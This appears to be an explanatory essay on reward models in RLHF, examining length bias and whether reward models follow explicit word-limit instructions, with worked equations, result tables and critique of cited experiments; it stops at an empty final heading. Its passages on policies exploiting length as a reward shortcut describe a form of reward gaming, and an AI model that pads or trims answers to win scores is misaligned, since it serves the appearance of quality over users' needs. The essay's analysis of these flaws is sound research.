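# Can reward models follow explicit length instructions?

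## Reward models, the preference for long answers, and length instructions

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that pushes a language model towards answers people prefer. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model serves as a proxy, fitted to examples of human choices, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. One known fault is that many reward models score answers partly by their length, which raises the question of how they behave when the prompt sets the length.

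### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels usually come from human annotators, though some datasets use website upvotes or another language model's verdicts. The labels don't record why a response was chosen, so an annotator who picks a response for its accuracy produces the same label as one who picks it for its thoroughness.

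The reward model is usually built from a language model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and normally uses that list to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the standard design that Lambert describes, the model takes the prompt and response as one text, and an added linear layer turns the hidden state at the last token into a single score. Every word of the prompt can therefore affect the score, including a number such as 150.

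To learn from pairs, the model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

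Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model gives the first response a 69% chance of being chosen. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response annotators chose. If they chose the first response, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or about 0.37. If they chose the second, it is $-\ln 0.31$, or about 1.17, and training pushes harder to raise the second score relative to the first.

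The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the probability at 69%, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. Any part of the score that depends only on the prompt also cancels, because both responses in a pair share a prompt. Training therefore depends only on differences between the responses, and the loss falls whenever the model learns to reward a feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whether or not that feature was the annotators' reason for choosing them.

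### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm in the studies of length is proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each response, training tries to raise

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

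where $\pi$ is the policy's probability for the response and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability under the model it started from, which had already learned from example answers. The second term is a penalty for drifting, with $\beta$ setting its strength. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

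Best-of-N selection needs no further training. The policy writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 16 candidates per prompt and 113 reward models. A reward model that always scored longer responses higher would select the longest of the 16 every time.

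Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Its loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is again a fixed starting model. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's own log-ratio standing where the score used to be. The substitution works because, for the policy that best satisfies the penalised objective above, that log-ratio times $\beta$ equals the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and such terms cancel. DPO and reward modelling therefore learn from the same comparisons, and a quirk in the pairs can reach the policy by either route.

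### Length bias

One of those quirks is length bias, which *BiasReducer* (2026) defines as a preference for longer or shorter responses independent of their quality. A longer answer is sometimes better because it has room for more information, and preferring it for that reason is not length bias.

The preference for long answers begins in the data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer response in a pair was the chosen one 55.7% of the time in WebGPT's human-labeled long-form answers, 59.6% in technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% in synthetic dialogues. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 59.78% for its evaluation pairs, which came from the OpenAssistant collection of human-written conversations.

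An imbalance of that size lets a model lower its loss by ignoring meaning and scoring the longer response higher by a fixed amount. If longer responses win 59.78% of pairs, the best fixed amount is $\ln(0.5978/0.4022)$, about 0.40, which lowers the average loss from 0.693 (pure guessing) to about 0.674. The gain is small, but the rule is easy to learn and requires no understanding of the question. Shen and colleagues describe length as a shortcut of this kind and suggest that annotators' own preference for longer text is a likely source.

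As early evidence, they trained a reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, used it to score 4,000 outputs from a language model, and plotted the scores against length. The scores rose with length, but the plot alone doesn't rule out that the longer outputs were simply better.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward model with the formula $1-|\text{len}(y)/L-1|$, which peaks when a response reaches a target length $L$ (156 tokens for WebGPT) and does not depend on its content. After PPO with this reward, the policy beat its starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT. A policy trained with the real reward model won 58%, so on this measure the learned reward added very little to what a token count could do. The judges were language models instead of people, and they may favour length themselves. But such a bias can't fully explain the result,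 because the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, while a baseline that picked the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty steered the policy towards fuller description instead of padding.

The problem has persisted since those early models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes longer outputs as a direct result of training policies with RLHF or DPO. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models can also be biased against long answers. The study tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, with three answers to each: a wrong one (184 words on average), a right one (171 words), and the same right one padded to 477 words. A model without length bias should pick the right answer over the wrong one equally often with or without the padding. All five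 showed a significant length-related bias. An older one favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones penalised padding so much that they preferred short wrong answers to long right ones, which Fein and colleagues link to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

### Length instructions

In all of these experiments, the prompt left the length of the answer open, as most prompts do. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences, a few paragraphs or several pages could satisfy. An annotator comparing two answers of different lengths has to guess which length the asker wanted.

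A length instruction states a bound in the prompt, such as "150 words or less" or "150 words or more", which removes the need to guess how long an answer the user wants. Yuan and colleagues used maximum lengths, putting a sentence with the limit before the original request. Cai and colleagues added minimum lengths.

A request to "be concise" sets no exact word limit, and what counts as concise depends on the question. A numerical bound does set an exact limit, once there is a rule for counting words. Under "150 words or less", answers of 20 and 149 words both pass and an answer of 151 words fails. A reward model could partly follow "be concise" by favouring shorter answers whenever the phrase appears. With a bound, whether it should favour the shorter or the longer response depends on the number, on whether the instruction says "or less" or "or more", and on the lengths of the two responses.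 Cai and colleagues note that current language models can respond to words like "concise" and "verbose" but struggle with explicit numbers.

A pair of real answers makes the difficulty plain. Yuan and colleagues asked one of their trained models for help with nicer handwriting, under several limits. With a limit of 40 words it wrote 31, squeezing its advice on practice, posture and guidelines into a sentence or two. With a limit of 80 it wrote 70 words, with a short list of tips. Without any limit it wrote 456. Now put the 31-word and the 70-word answers side by side under new instructions:

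| Length instruction | 31-word answer | 70-word answer | Which should score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words or less | obeys | breaks | the 31-word answer |
| 50 words or more | breaks | obeys | the 70-word answer |
| 80 words or less | obeys | obeys | whichever is better in content |

The texts are the same in every row. In the first two rows the correct ranking flips because of one word in the prompt.

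No fixed preference about length can get both of those rows right. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a quality term $q(y)$, a length term $k \cdot \text{len}(y)$, and some amount that depends on the prompt alone. The prompt's share cancels when two responses are compared, and the short answer's lead over the long one is

$$q(y_{31}) - q(y_{70}) - 39k$$

under either instruction. If the lead is positive, the model is right about "50 words or less" and wrong about "50 words or more". If it is negative, the reverse holds. A stronger taste for length, or for brevity, only settles which of the two rows the model misses. The newer reward models that mark down padding are no better placed here than the older ones that reward it.

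A model can get both rows right only if the effect of length on its score changes with the instruction. It must identify the number in the prompt and whether the response should be above or below it, estimate the response's length, compare the two, and give the result enough weight to override other differences between the answers. The standard design allows this because the network processes the prompt and response together, but ordinary preference data does little to train this ability. Yuan and colleagues examined released preference datasets and judged that they contain few length instructions, so ignoring such instructions would barely raise a model's training loss.

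Cai and colleagues tested ordinary reward models on pairs in which only one response kept to the stated length limit, and the models scored close to 50%, the level of guessing. One might expect a length-biased model to do better, since its scores already vary with length and it could use the same estimate of length to apply the instruction. But the scores may instead depend on things that accompany length, such as the number of points an answer makes, and the model may have no measure of length to compare with a limit of 50 words.

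## Do reward models read the prompt? The empty-prompt and swapped-prompt experiment

Before testing length instructions, Cai and colleagues checked whether the prompt affects which of two responses a reward model ranks higher. A model that ranks two responses the same way under every prompt is also an instruction-blind scorer, meaning its ranking does not change when the length instruction changes.

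### Data, models and manipulations

Cai and colleagues built the pairs from the first turn of English conversations in OpenAssistant, where annotators had ranked several replies to each opening request. They used the top-ranked reply as the chosen response and the second-ranked reply as the rejected one. The two replies are close in quality, which is probably one reason why none of the accuracies below is high.

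They set aside 10% of the pairs for evaluation. Of the rest, 30% provided example answers for ordinary fine-tuning and 70% trained the reward models. The reported accuracies all fit an evaluation set of 368 pairs, which would make the reward models' training set very small, at about 2,300 pairs.

The six reward models started from the base and instruct versions of Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (the last number in each name is the parameter count in billions). The base versions had only learned to predict text, while the instruct versions had already been trained by their developers to answer requests. Only the base versions were trained on the example answers before reward training.

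Cai and colleagues then ran each model on the evaluation pairs three times, first with the true prompts, then with every prompt replaced by the words "empty prompt", and finally with each pair given the prompt of another item. In the last run, two answers about handwriting might follow a question about tax. In all three runs, they counted a ranking as accurate if it favoured the response that annotators had chosen for the original prompt.

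### Accuracy and agreement

The first three numeric columns give accuracy in per cent. The last two give the share of pairs in which the same response won as with the true prompt.

| Starting model | True prompt | "Empty prompt" | Swapped prompt | Same winner, "empty prompt" | Same winner, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 63.9 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 62.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
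| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 57.1 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0 | 62.2 | 60.6 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 56.3 | 60.1 | 61.4 | 89.4 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.9 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 88.6 | 87.3 |

Removing or swapping the prompt did not lower the models' average accuracy, which was 60.1% with the true prompt, 61.6% with an empty prompt and 60.6% with a swapped one.

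The agreement figures are more informative, because two sets of rankings can be equally accurate while being right about different pairs. Two unrelated scorers that were each right 60% of the time would agree on only 52% of pairs ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Each model's rankings before and after the prompt was changed agreed on 85% to 92% of pairs. For a rough comparison, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) retrained a small reward model on the same data with the same settings, and the copies disagreed on 15% to 19% of pairs. Changing the prompt in Cai and colleagues' experiment altered the rankings of 8% to 15% of pairs, which is no more than retraining did.

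There is also no sign that the prompt helped in the pairs where it changed the ranking. When a ranking flips, exactly one of the two rankings matches the annotators' (leaving aside tied scores). On average across the six models, "empty prompt" flipped 10.6% of pairs and raised accuracy by 1.5 points. So out of every 100 pairs, about 4.5 flipped from right to wrong when the prompt was removed, and about 6 flipped from wrong to right. With this few pairs, the gap is too small to show that the prompt reduced accuracy.

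Cai and colleagues conclude that the prompt is not the main driver of these preferences. That seems right for these models and pairs, but a good judge might also have kept many of its rankings. Both responses in a pair usually address the request, so relevance rarely separates them, and a reader can often infer the question from the answers. Someone given two answers about handwriting without the question, for example, could guess it and still notice that one answer was muddled. When the prompt is swapped, both answers are irrelevant and there is no correct ranking, so judging by general quality is reasonable. It is hard to say how much of the 90% agreement is a fault without knowing how often human judges would keep their choice in the same conditions.

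### How much of the ranking is length?

Always picking the longer response would be right in 59.78% of evaluation pairs. That would beat three of the six models, and the best of the six scored only four points higher.

Cai and colleagues also broke accuracy down by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. They don't give a unit, but it is probably words, since their length instructions count words. The bottom row gives inferred numbers of pairs, chosen to best fit the percentages.

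| Chosen response is | Shorter by 100 or more | Shorter by 50–100 | Shorter by up to 50 | Longer by up to 50 | Longer by 50–100 | Longer by 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 9.1% | 6.1% | 39.0% | 84.4% | 89.8% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 15.2% | 29.9% | 81.7% | 91.8% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2% | 9.1% | 40.3% | 67.9% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Pairs (inferred) | 33 | 33 | 77 | 109 | 49 | 67 |

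A scorer that followed quality and ignored length should do about equally well on both sides of this table. These models did far worse than guessing on the left. When annotators preferred a much shorter answer, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct backed the longer one about nine times in ten. (The difference between its 9.1% and 6.1% is a single pair.)

Across all bins, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct picked the longer response about 84% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 82% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75%. The annotators did so about 60% of the time, so the models exaggerated the preference in their data. A modest bonus for length could cause this, because it would decide every pair of responses that the model otherwise scores about equally.

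Length alone does not decide the rankings, so it cannot fully explain why they survive a change of prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked the shorter response first in roughly a quarter of pairs, and the "empty prompt" condition changed its winner in only 11%. Even if the shorter response had originally won every pair that changed, it would still have won about 12% of all pairs both with and without the true prompt. Something in the responses other than their length must have decided those pairs. The same calculation for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct gives about 7%.

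Even where the longer response won, it may have won because of its content. To separate length from content, Cai and colleagues later rewrote each chosen response at three lengths while keeping its meaning. The ordinary reward models' scores rose from the shortest version to the longest, so length, or the extra wording that comes with it, has some effect of its own. The prompt swaps can't show how large that effect is, because they leave the responses unchanged.

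### Scores can move while rankings stay put

The prompt still affects the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six publicly released reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored each response under its own prompt and under four random ones. The response's own prompt gave the highest score in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. The wrong prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced the real responses with one stock reply, the original prompt's advantage disappeared. This shows that the models were detecting whether the prompt and response belonged together, not just giving higher scores to certain prompts.

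Both findings can be true, because a wrong prompt can lower the scores of both responses equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. If scores of 1.2 and 0.4 fall to −1.3 and −2.1 under a wrong prompt, the first response still leads by 0.8, so Cai and colleagues' agreement measure can't detect the drop.

Scores may also change less when the question is missing than when it is wrong. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that, for worked solutions to reasoning problems, deleting the question generally changed the reward less than deleting parts of the solution. A worked solution usually reveals the question, and a missing question does not contradict the solution.

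To follow a length instruction, a reward model has to change the gap between the two responses' scores, in a direction that depends on the length limit. Lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't help.

### Separating the prompt's share of a preference

The most direct independent study of whether reward models read the prompt is by Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They took two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model, and replaced the prompts with random ones from the same data. They then recomputed the differences between the model's scores for paired responses. The differences stayed centred on their original values.

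Their explanation is that a given pair of responses normally appears in the training data with one prompt and one label, so a model can lower its loss by learning which response won without using the prompt. The training loss penalises this only if the same two responses also appear under another prompt with the opposite label.

To measure the problem, Mao and colleagues split each score difference into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the first response's lead over the second under prompt $x$. The prompt-free part is the constant $c$ that satisfies

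$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta(x)-c)\big]=\tfrac12,$$

where the average runs over prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have produced those two responses. In words, $c$ is the amount to subtract so that, averaged over prompts, neither response is favoured. The remainder, $\Delta(x)-c$, is the prompt-related part.

Suppose the 31-word and 70-word handwriting answers are scored under two equally likely prompts, "50 words or less" and "50 words or more". If a scorer gives the short answer a lead of 1 under the first prompt and −1 under the second, then $c=0$ and the whole preference comes from the prompt. A scorer that ignores the length instruction might give the short answer a lead of −1 under both prompts, in which case $c=-1$ and none of the preference comes from the prompt.

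Mao and colleagues used the split to track a reward model as it learned length bias. They built a training set of paired Reddit answers, with the longer answer chosen in 80% of pairs, and used it to train a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The prompt-free part grew quickly in favour of longer responses, while the prompt-related part rose slowly. They then trained first on the pairs with small prompt-free differences and left the rest for later. The average score on RewardBench, a set of pairs with an agreed better answer, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the same method raised the score from 72% to 82%.

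Those gains fit the idea that neglect of the prompt was lowering accuracy, but the method also changes which pairs the model trains on and when, which could help for other reasons. Mao and colleagues also caution that real scores may not divide neatly into two additive parts, so they use the split to choose training pairs and the full score for ranking.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing length instructions. For half of the Reddit pairs, they added a copy with the label reversed and a new sentence in the prompt asking for a response "as long as possible" or "as short as possible", whichever suited the originally rejected answer. The same two responses now appeared with opposite labels, and a model could work out which label applied only by using the prompt. Ordinary training still produced a model whose preferences came mostly from the prompt-free part, and it tended to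 favour the originally rejected answers. Its RewardBench average was 46.4%, against 52.0% for a model trained without the reversed copies.

This is weak evidence against the idea that a few contrasting prompts will fix the problem. The model was small, and every score was close to chance. RewardBench also covers chat, safety and reasoning, so it doesn't measure whether the model had learned to obey the added sentences.

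Newer reward models do better when a prompt spells out a style. *RMGAP* (2026) starts from four responses that differ in style and has a language model write a prompt to suit each one. For example, a prompt asking for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal response, while one asking for material for a teenagers' safety workshop suits a chatty one. A scorer that ignored the prompt would get at most 50% on this test, because any ranking that is right for one prompt is wrong for another. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70%. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, the same model scored responses highest under their own prompt 99% of the time, so it is much better at detecting that a response answers a different question than at choosing which of several relevant responses best fits the prompt.

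A numerical limit is even harder to infer from the response, so a reward model has to get the number from the prompt. An answer about handwriting reveals its topic, and a chatty answer hints at its intended reader. But the prompt for a 70-word answer could have set a limit of 80 words, a limit of 50 that the writer ignored, or no limit at all.

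## The length-compliance test and its near-50% scores

To test length instructions, Cai and colleagues needed pairs of responses that differed in little besides length. If the shorter response were also better, a scorer given the instruction "100 words or less" could choose it for its quality, without using the word limit. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite existing answers at different lengths, then chose a limit that only one of two rewrites met.

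### Rewriting answers for a fairer quality test

Cai and colleagues originally did the rewriting to get evaluation pairs on which length bias gives no advantage. In the original pairs, always picking the longer response was right nearly 60% of the time.

For each original pair, GPT-4o wrote two new versions of the chosen response. It was instructed to keep the meaning similar and make the response longer or shorter, with no target length. To check that the quality had not changed, GPT-4o then compared each new version with the original and judged whether one was better or the two were equal.

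GPT-4o also wrote two new versions of the rejected response. One had to be longer than the first version of the chosen response, and the other had to be shorter than the second version. GPT-4o checked the meaning again, and a program checked the lengths. Cai and colleagues used separate instructions for expanding and shortening because GPT-4o has trouble writing to a given length.

Suppose a good answer has versions of 70 and 130 words, and a weaker answer has versions of 90 and 110 words. One test item pairs the good 70-word answer with the weaker 90-word answer, and the other pairs the good 130-word answer with the weaker 110-word answer. A scorer that always prefers the longer response gets the first item wrong and the second right, so it scores 50%.

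These items form the quality set, and a model's score on this set is its quality accuracy. Ordinary reward models built from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 60.75% and 59.31%, compared with 62.8% and 63.0% on the original pairs. Both quality accuracies are well above 50%, so the models had learned something about quality besides length.

Cai and colleagues also had 20 volunteers check the set. They asked each volunteer to judge 10 random items by meaning alone, ignoring length and format. The volunteers agreed with the set's labels on 181 of 200 judgments (90.5%), which suggests that the better answer usually remained better after rewriting.

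The check covered only the quality set, in which each item compares a chosen response with a rejected one. The length test compares two versions of the same chosen response, and the volunteers did not judge whether the two versions were equally good.

### Adding a word limit

Cai and colleagues built the length set from the two versions of each chosen response, leaving out the rejected responses. They picked a word limit between the two lengths and added a sentence stating it before the original request. If the versions had 70 and 130 words, the new prompt might begin "Answer the following instruction using 100 words or less," a limit that only the 70-word version obeys. A reward model's length accuracy is the share of items for which it gives the version that obeys the limit the higher score.

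The two versions may not be equal in quality. GPT-4o compared each with the original answer, not with the other version, so two small differences could add up. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o has a length bias and added the checks for that reason, but GPT-4o also carried out the check on meaning. If the longer versions tend to be slightly better, a reward model that judges quality well will make some extra mistakes under "or less".

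The procedure sets no minimum gap between the two lengths. A pair of 80 and 83 words counts as much as a pair of 70 and 130, although the lengths in the first pair are much harder to tell apart.

A bigger limitation is that the number in the instruction never affects the right answer. The limit always falls between the two lengths, so the shorter version is always right for "or less" instructions and the longer version for "or more" instructions. A scorer that used only the word "less" or "more" from the instruction, and ignored the number, could get every item right.

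The test is therefore easier than following real length instructions. In practice both responses may obey the limit, as the 31-word and 70-word handwriting answers did under "80 words or less", and the scorer needs to use the number to know that it should judge them on content. Because the task is so easy, a low score is stronger evidence that a model can't follow length instructions, but a high score wouldn't prove that it can compare a word count with a limit.

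### The scores

Cai and colleagues tested the six ordinary reward models from the prompt-swapping experiment, all trained on OpenAssistant pairs without added length instructions. They later trained three more on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and tested them on the same length set. The table gives length accuracy in per cent.

| Starting model | Trained on OpenAssistant | Trained on HH-RLHF |
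|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 52.41 | |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 51.77 | 59.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 52.24 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.88 | 52.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 51.92 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.04 | 51.60 |

Two further models, built from the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 51.28% and 53.53%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and starting from an instruct model didn't help much. The one exception to the near-50% pattern is the smallest model trained on HH-RLHF, which scored 59.36%.

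The number of test items determines how far a score must be from 50% to be meaningful. Cai and colleagues don't state this number, but the reported percentages suggest it is 312. Scores of 153, 163 and 165 out of 312 give 49.04%, 52.24% and 52.88%, which all appear in the table. Most of the paper's other length accuracies also fit 312, and the fit is too good to be a coincidence. A few don't fit, including 52.41%, 51.77% and 59.36%, and these may contain small errors or come from a slightly different set.

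For a scorer that guesses independently on 312 items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{312}}\approx 0.028,$$

or about 2.8 percentage points. About 95% of such scorers would land between 44.5% and 55.5%. All six OpenAssistant models fall within that range, so none of them is clearly better than guessing.

The 59.36% is about 3.3 standard errors above 50%. If all eleven scorers were guessing, the chance that at least one would land that far from 50% is about 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A score of exactly 59.36% isn't possible on 312 items, so the figure may be a misprint, but the nearest possible scores, 59.29% and 59.62%, would support the same conclusion. The cause is less clear. The same starting model scored 51.77% after OpenAssistant training, and two larger models scored close to 50% after HH-RLHF training, so neither the starting model nor the dataset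 explains the result alone.

The test is also too small to rule out a weak ability to follow length instructions. If a model followed the instruction in a share $f$ of items and guessed in the rest, its expected accuracy would be $0.5 + f/2$. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 52.88% after OpenAssistant training, and adding two standard errors gives about 58.5%, which would correspond to following the instruction in about one item in six.

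### What a score of 50% means

A scorer with a strong, perfectly consistent preference can still get 50%, the score expected from guessing, depending on how many items say "or less" and how many say "or more".

A hypothetical test has 100 items, each with a shorter response, a longer response, and a length limit that falls between their lengths. One scorer guesses, another always prefers the longer response, and a third always prefers the response that obeys the limit.

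| Scorer | 50 "or less" and 50 "or more" | 100 "or less" |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | about 50 right | about 50 right |
| Always prefers the longer response | 50 right | 0 right |
| Always prefers the response that obeys | 100 right | 100 right |

With an even mix, the scorer that always favors the longer response gets every "or more" item right and every "or less" item wrong. Its total matches the guesser's, although its choices aren't random. If all the items say "or less", it gets them all wrong. The compliant scorer gets full marks on both sets, so a score near 50% shows that a scorer failed to follow the instructions, but not what it did instead.

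An instruction-blind scorer gets exactly 50% on an even mix if every pair appears twice, once under each kind of limit. However strong its length bias, it gets one of the two items right and the other wrong, as with the 31-word and 70-word handwriting answers.

With other mixes, a length preference raises or lowers the score. Let $p$ be the share of "or less" items, and let $q$ be the share of pairs in which an instruction-blind scorer prefers the longer response. If its preference is equally strong in both groups of pairs, its expected accuracy is

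$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q=\tfrac12-2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, trained on OpenAssistant, preferred the longer response in about 84% of the original evaluation pairs. If it had the same preference here and ignored the length instruction, it would score 50% when half the items were "or less" items, 43% when 60% were, and 16% when all were. Depending on the mix, the same model could therefore appear to choose at random or to favor responses that violate the instruction.

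### Which limits the test used

Cai and colleagues don't give the mix of limits or report accuracy separately for "or less" and "or more" in the first version of their paper, its revision, or their ICLR 2026 slides.

Some of the reported details suggest that the set contains only "or less" items. The appendix on the length set covers only that case, with the shorter version as the right answer. The main text also refers to using the same kind of limit as Yuan and colleagues, who used only maximum lengths.

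But the same appendix refers to a later definition of the length limit that includes both "or less" and "or more", so the "or less" case may be only an illustration.

The number of items also suggests that the test used both kinds of limit. In the experiments with HH-RLHF and Qwen2.5-1.5B, all 20 quality accuracies are consistent with a set of 312 items, which would be 156 prompts with two items each. Each prompt supplies only one pair of rewritten chosen responses, so the length set would have 156 pairs. The simplest way to get 312 length items from these is to show each pair under both limits. This is again an inference, and it assumes that the two sets used the same prompts.

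The ordinary models' scores of about 52% are easier to explain if the set contains both upper and lower length limits. These models clearly scored longer responses higher on the original pairs, so if the instruction had no effect, they should have scored far below 50% on a set made up only of "or less" items.

Cai and colleagues also trained some models on only half of the extra data used in their later method, and some of these scored below 50% on length. A scorer that ignores the instructions can't score below 50% if every pair appears under both limits. A model that responded to the limits backwards could, but it's not obvious why that training would cause this. The low scores would be easier to explain if the test set contained only "or less" items, because a model that preferred longer responses would then score below 50%. On balance, a set with both limits seems more likely, but we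 would need separate scores for each limit to be sure.

If every pair does appear under both limits, a score's difference from 50% shows whether more pairs changed ranking in the right direction or the wrong one. A pair contributes two right answers if the model's ranking of it changes in the right direction between the limits, none if it changes in the wrong direction, and one if it doesn't change. After OpenAssistant training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 165 of 312 items right, nine more than half, so right changes outnumbered wrong ones by nine. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 153 right, so it had three more wrong changes than right ones. The 59.36% model would have had about 29 more right changes than wrong ones out of 156 pairs, which would be weak but real evidence of compliance.

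If all the items say "or less", Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's score would instead mean that it preferred the shorter version about half the time, up from 16% in the original pairs. The rewriting might have caused that change if the model had favored longer answers for their additional content, but the rise in ordinary models' scores across rewrites of increasing length is evidence against this. If the rewriting didn't cause it, the instruction must have moved many rankings towards the shorter version, and a score near 50% would suggest partial compliance. A score of 59.36% would also be ambiguous, because a simple preference for shorter answers could produce it.

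If the test used a roughly even mix of limits and each pair appeared only once, a scorer that ignores the length instruction would score about 50% on average, but its actual score would depend on which pairs happened to get which limit.

### Why the models might fail

Cai and colleagues conclude that reward models acquire length bias "unconsciously" during preference training and "lack explicit awareness of length as a measurable attribute". This could mean that the models don't use a response's length to decide whether it obeys a limit, or that they have no internal estimate of length. If the test set contains both limits, the scores support the first reading. They can't establish the second, because a model could estimate length internally without its score depending on how that estimate compares with the limit.

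The argument is also in some tension with the abstract published at ICLR 2026, where Cai and colleagues treat length bias as a sign that language models are inherently sensitive to length. If so, the models have at least some information about length. The two claims are compatible if length affects scores only through features that accompany it. For instance, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the effect to how much information a response contains.

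A simpler explanation is that the training data never taught the models to follow length instructions. Cai and colleagues added no such instructions to the OpenAssistant pairs, and Yuan and colleagues found that ordinary preference data contains few of them. A model trained on such data might fail just as badly if the prompt asked for an answer in rhyme or without the letter "e".

If this explanation is right, suitable training examples should fix the problem, and in later experiments length accuracy did rise to between 84% and 95% after training on length instructions. But Cai and colleagues expected the same improvement because they thought such training would give the models a clear perception of length. The rise doesn't show whether training created a measure of length or taught the models to use one they already had. The models don't even need a numerical measure, because they can pass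 this test by learning that "less" goes with the shorter answer.

Another possibility is that the models give too little weight to the prompt when they rank responses, whatever it asks for. In the prompt-swapping experiment, replacing the entire prompt changed only 8% to 15% of rankings. If switching from "or less" to "or more" changed rankings just as often, and always in the right direction, accuracy would be only 54% to 57.5% on a set that shows every pair under both limits. If some changes went the wrong way, accuracy would be even lower, close to what the six models scored.

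That calculation is only a rough guide, because the swapped-prompt figures come from different pairs. Two versions of the same answer should have more similar scores than two unrelated answers, so a smaller effect of the prompt could reverse their order. Still, the calculation shows that a general neglect of the prompt could explain the near-50% scores without any special difficulty with length. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing the same models on instructions about tone or format, again using pairs in which only one response complies. A model that ignores prompts in general would fail those tests too, while one that has trouble only with length should do better.

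Reward models may neglect the prompt because of the training data, as Mao and colleagues argue. But their experiment with reversed labels suggests that adding contrasting prompts doesn't always solve this, so missing examples may not be the only cause.

The models might also be unable to count words. They read text as tokens, which don't correspond exactly to words, and Cai and colleagues encountered GPT-4o's trouble with length when they built the test. Poor counting would matter a lot if a reward model had to decide whether a single answer was over 100 words.

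Difficulty counting words is a weaker explanation for failure on this test, which only requires picking the shorter response under "or less" and the longer one under "or more". A person can usually see which of two answers is longer without counting the words. Counting would matter mainly when the lengths are nearly equal, so if it were the main obstacle, the models should do well on pairs like 70 and 130 words and drop towards 50% on pairs like 80 and 83. An overall score near 50% makes that pattern unlikely, unless most of the pairs were very close in length.

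## Training directly on length instructions: LIFT and LIFT-plus

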